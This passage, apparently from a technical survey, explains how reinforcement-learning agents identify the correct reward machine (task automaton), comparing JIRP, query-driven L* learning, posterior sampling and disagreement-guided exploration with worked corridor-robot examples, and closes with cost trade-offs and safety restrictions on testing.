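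JIRP can keep a wrong machine if that machine correctly predicts every reward the agent receives. Suppose the robot in the five-cell corridor starts next to the office, and JIRP's current hypothesis is the coffee automaton but the true task is the second-stop automaton. The robot learns the seven-step route to the coffee machine and back. It receives the reward it expects, so it never discovers the three-step route that enters the office twice.

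JIRP relies on random actions to escape. If the robot acts at random 10% of the time, it steps in the wrong direction 5% of the time, and about one episode in 360 begins with two office visits. If it started one cell farther from the office, the rate would fall to one in 6,900. The robot might well come across *oo* early in training, before it has settled on a route, but it probably wouldn't in a large building.

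The robot discovers the opposite mistake by acting on it. If its hypothesis is the second-stop automaton but the task requires coffee, it enters the office twice and receives no reward, which is a counterexample to the hypothesis. Acting on a single hypothesis therefore exposes automata that predict too much reward on the agent's route, but not necessarily those that overlook a better route.

Rens and colleagues prove a guarantee with the same gap. If the agent follows the best policy for its hypothesis, it almost surely either earns the long-run reward the hypothesis predicts or finds a counterexample. To catch a wrong hypothesis in the first case, they ask an expert for a reward level the agent should be able to reach. In the corridor, with a reset after each success, the seven-step route earns a reward every eight steps and the three-step route every four. If the expert says that a reward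 every five steps is possible, the coffee automaton must be wrong, so the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample.

These learners miss traces of failures, detours and unfinished attempts. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* notes that an agent exploiting a given machine may collect successes along only one path. It proposes adding traces generated from the existing machine. This preserves what the learner already has, but the generated traces repeat any mistake in the machine.

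### Producing a requested trace

Another approach lets an automaton learner choose the traces and has the agent produce them. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) combines L* with Q-learning. For each trace that L* queries, the agent trains on a temporary machine that gives a reward of 1 whenever the next event of the trace occurs. The agent keeps a separate set of *Q*-values for the real task.

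The temporary machine ignores events that come out of turn, so an agent asked for *cc* earns full reward for *coc*, even though that trace doesn't answer the question about *cc*. After 500 unsuccessful episodes, the algorithm provisionally records "no" and corrects this if the trace turns up later. With 800-step episodes, one such question can use 400,000 steps. If the agent produces the trace in only one episode in a thousand, there is a 61% chance that all 500 episodes fail.

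The method still did better than JIRP in the office world. On three tasks, it converged after an average of 0.2, 1.8 and 4.0 million steps. The SAT-based version of JIRP converged only on the third, after 4.5 million steps.

Rens and colleagues assume known transition probabilities and compute a plan for each requested trace. The agent can maximise the probability of producing the trace in one attempt, or minimise the expected number of steps including restarts. These two objectives can favour very different plans. A plan that succeeds 90% of the time and takes 100 steps per attempt needs about 111 steps on average, while one that succeeds half of the time and takes 10 steps per attempt needs 20. The agent has more freedom if it plans for any trace on which the candidates disagree instead of a requested one, since it can use whichever is easiest to produce.

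### Acting on one candidate drawn at random

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, needs no joint states. The agent draws one candidate from the posterior, follows the best policy for that candidate, updates the posterior and draws again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a version for environments with memory, in which the agent keeps each draw for a whole planning horizon. For task automata, it is natural to keep each draw for one episode, because an agent that drew a new candidate at every step might turn back from the office before finishing the test.

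After the earlier demonstration, the coffee automaton has a probability of 96% and the second-stop automaton 4%. The robot therefore draws the second-stop automaton once in 25 episodes on average. When it does, it enters the office twice, and the result shows which automaton is correct. This is about 14 times faster than relying on random mistakes, but a planned test takes only one episode.

Posterior sampling also leaves some differences untested. For the six candidates with permanent success, the best plans in the corridor produce only the traces *oo*, *cc* and *co*. If *oo* and *cc* earn nothing, the coffee automaton and the odd-number automaton remain. The same plan is best for both, so the robot loses no reward in this corridor by not telling them apart. The difference could matter if its owner later reuses the automaton in a building where the robot has to pass the coffee machine twice.

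### Disagreement among several reward machines

Little published work up to 2026 uses disagreement among several reward machines to guide exploration. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) suggested directing exploration towards traces that would help EDSM decide which states to merge. It found that discovering one reward strongly biased its algorithms and made others harder to find. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) uses Seung and colleagues' committee idea, but its models predict how the environment responds, not what the task is. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026) proposes using progress through a formula to guide exploration, but it considers only one given formula and describes the use in reward machines as conceptual.

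The closest experiment is in Shehab and colleagues' 2026 work on reward machines with an unknown labelling. Their algorithm samples up to 200 candidates and searches for pairs of trajectories that end in the same environment state, giving priority to pairs that end in the same machine state under half of the candidates and in different machine states under the other half. It then checks whether the expert acts differently after the two trajectories. This avoids the exponential growth of joint planning, because the time needed to run a trajectory through every candidate is proportional to the number of candidates.

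On the patrol task, 1,152 candidates remained after the initial traces of up to six steps. When the learner chose pairs using samples of 200 candidates, only the true machine and its renamings remained by a length of 13 in 29 of 30 trials. Randomly chosen pairs left 378 candidates on average. Choosing pairs with the samples also reduced the memory for constraints from about 25 GB to 0.15 GB and roughly halved the running time. But the learner runs no episodes itself, and instead queries the expert's policy, which it can do after any trajectory.

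Experiments have shown that a robot can perform runs chosen to distinguish between candidate formulas, with a person judging the runs. They have also shown that choosing trajectories to distinguish between candidate reward machines works when an expert's policy supplies the answers. An agent that acts so that several reward machines disagree, and learns from the resulting rewards, has been proposed but not yet shown to work in experiments.

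### The price of an informative episode

Testing sometimes raises the expected return of the same episode. In the corridor, with the earlier discount of 0.9 per step, fetching coffee first succeeds under both automata and returns 0.53. Testing by entering the office twice returns 0.81 if the second-stop automaton is right. If it is wrong, the robot still has to fetch the coffee, and the episode returns 0.35. With equal probabilities, the expected return from testing is 0.58, so the robot should test first.

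If the coffee automaton has a probability of 96%, the test loses 0.16 on average. It has a 4% chance of revealing a shortcut that gains 0.28 in each later episode, so the expected gain exceeds this loss after about 15 more episodes. A robot that will deliver coffee only once should skip the test.

Telling candidate tasks apart takes more episodes when rewards are noisy. One method in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) averages the rewards over repeated samples of the same trace, so the agent has to be able to produce that trace on demand. If an attempt succeeds 10% of the time, collecting 20 samples takes 200 episodes on average.

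These calculations assume that the next episode starts afresh. Rens and colleagues make this assumption explicit by adding a reset action, and acknowledge that resetting a real system isn't always feasible. A reset also won't undo physical damage, such as a broken vase. JIRP's convergence proof raises another concern, because it requires the agent to eventually explore every possible trajectory up to a certain length, including the harmful ones.

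### Testing without breaking likely rules

Shah and colleagues' robot deliberately performs runs that its own belief rates as close as possible to a 50% chance of being unacceptable. For a dinner table that is harmless. A robot near lava would need a restriction, which it could build as follows:

1. Keep enough of the most probable candidates that those left out have a total probability of at most δ.
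2. In each candidate kept, mark the states that record a broken prohibition.
3. Remove every joint state that contains a marked state. Then repeatedly remove any action that could lead to a removed state, and any state with no actions left.
4. Plan to reach a disagreement using only what remains.

If the starting state remains and the probabilities are correct, the run breaks a rule of the true task with probability at most δ. If every action has a small risk of slipping, the third step may remove everything, and the designer would have to allow a small probability of violation instead.

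The restriction prevents some tests. If two likely candidates disagree only about whether an event is forbidden, every informative run breaks a rule under one of them. The agent would then have to ask a person or run the test in a simulator that implements the true rule.

An automaton also doesn't specify which failures are harmful. The robot with one cup and two possible offices will permanently fail one of the candidates whichever office it delivers to. If the restriction forbids every permanent failure, the robot can't deliver the coffee at all, although the worst outcome is a cup in the wrong office. A designer therefore has to mark which failures do lasting harm and let the robot risk the others.
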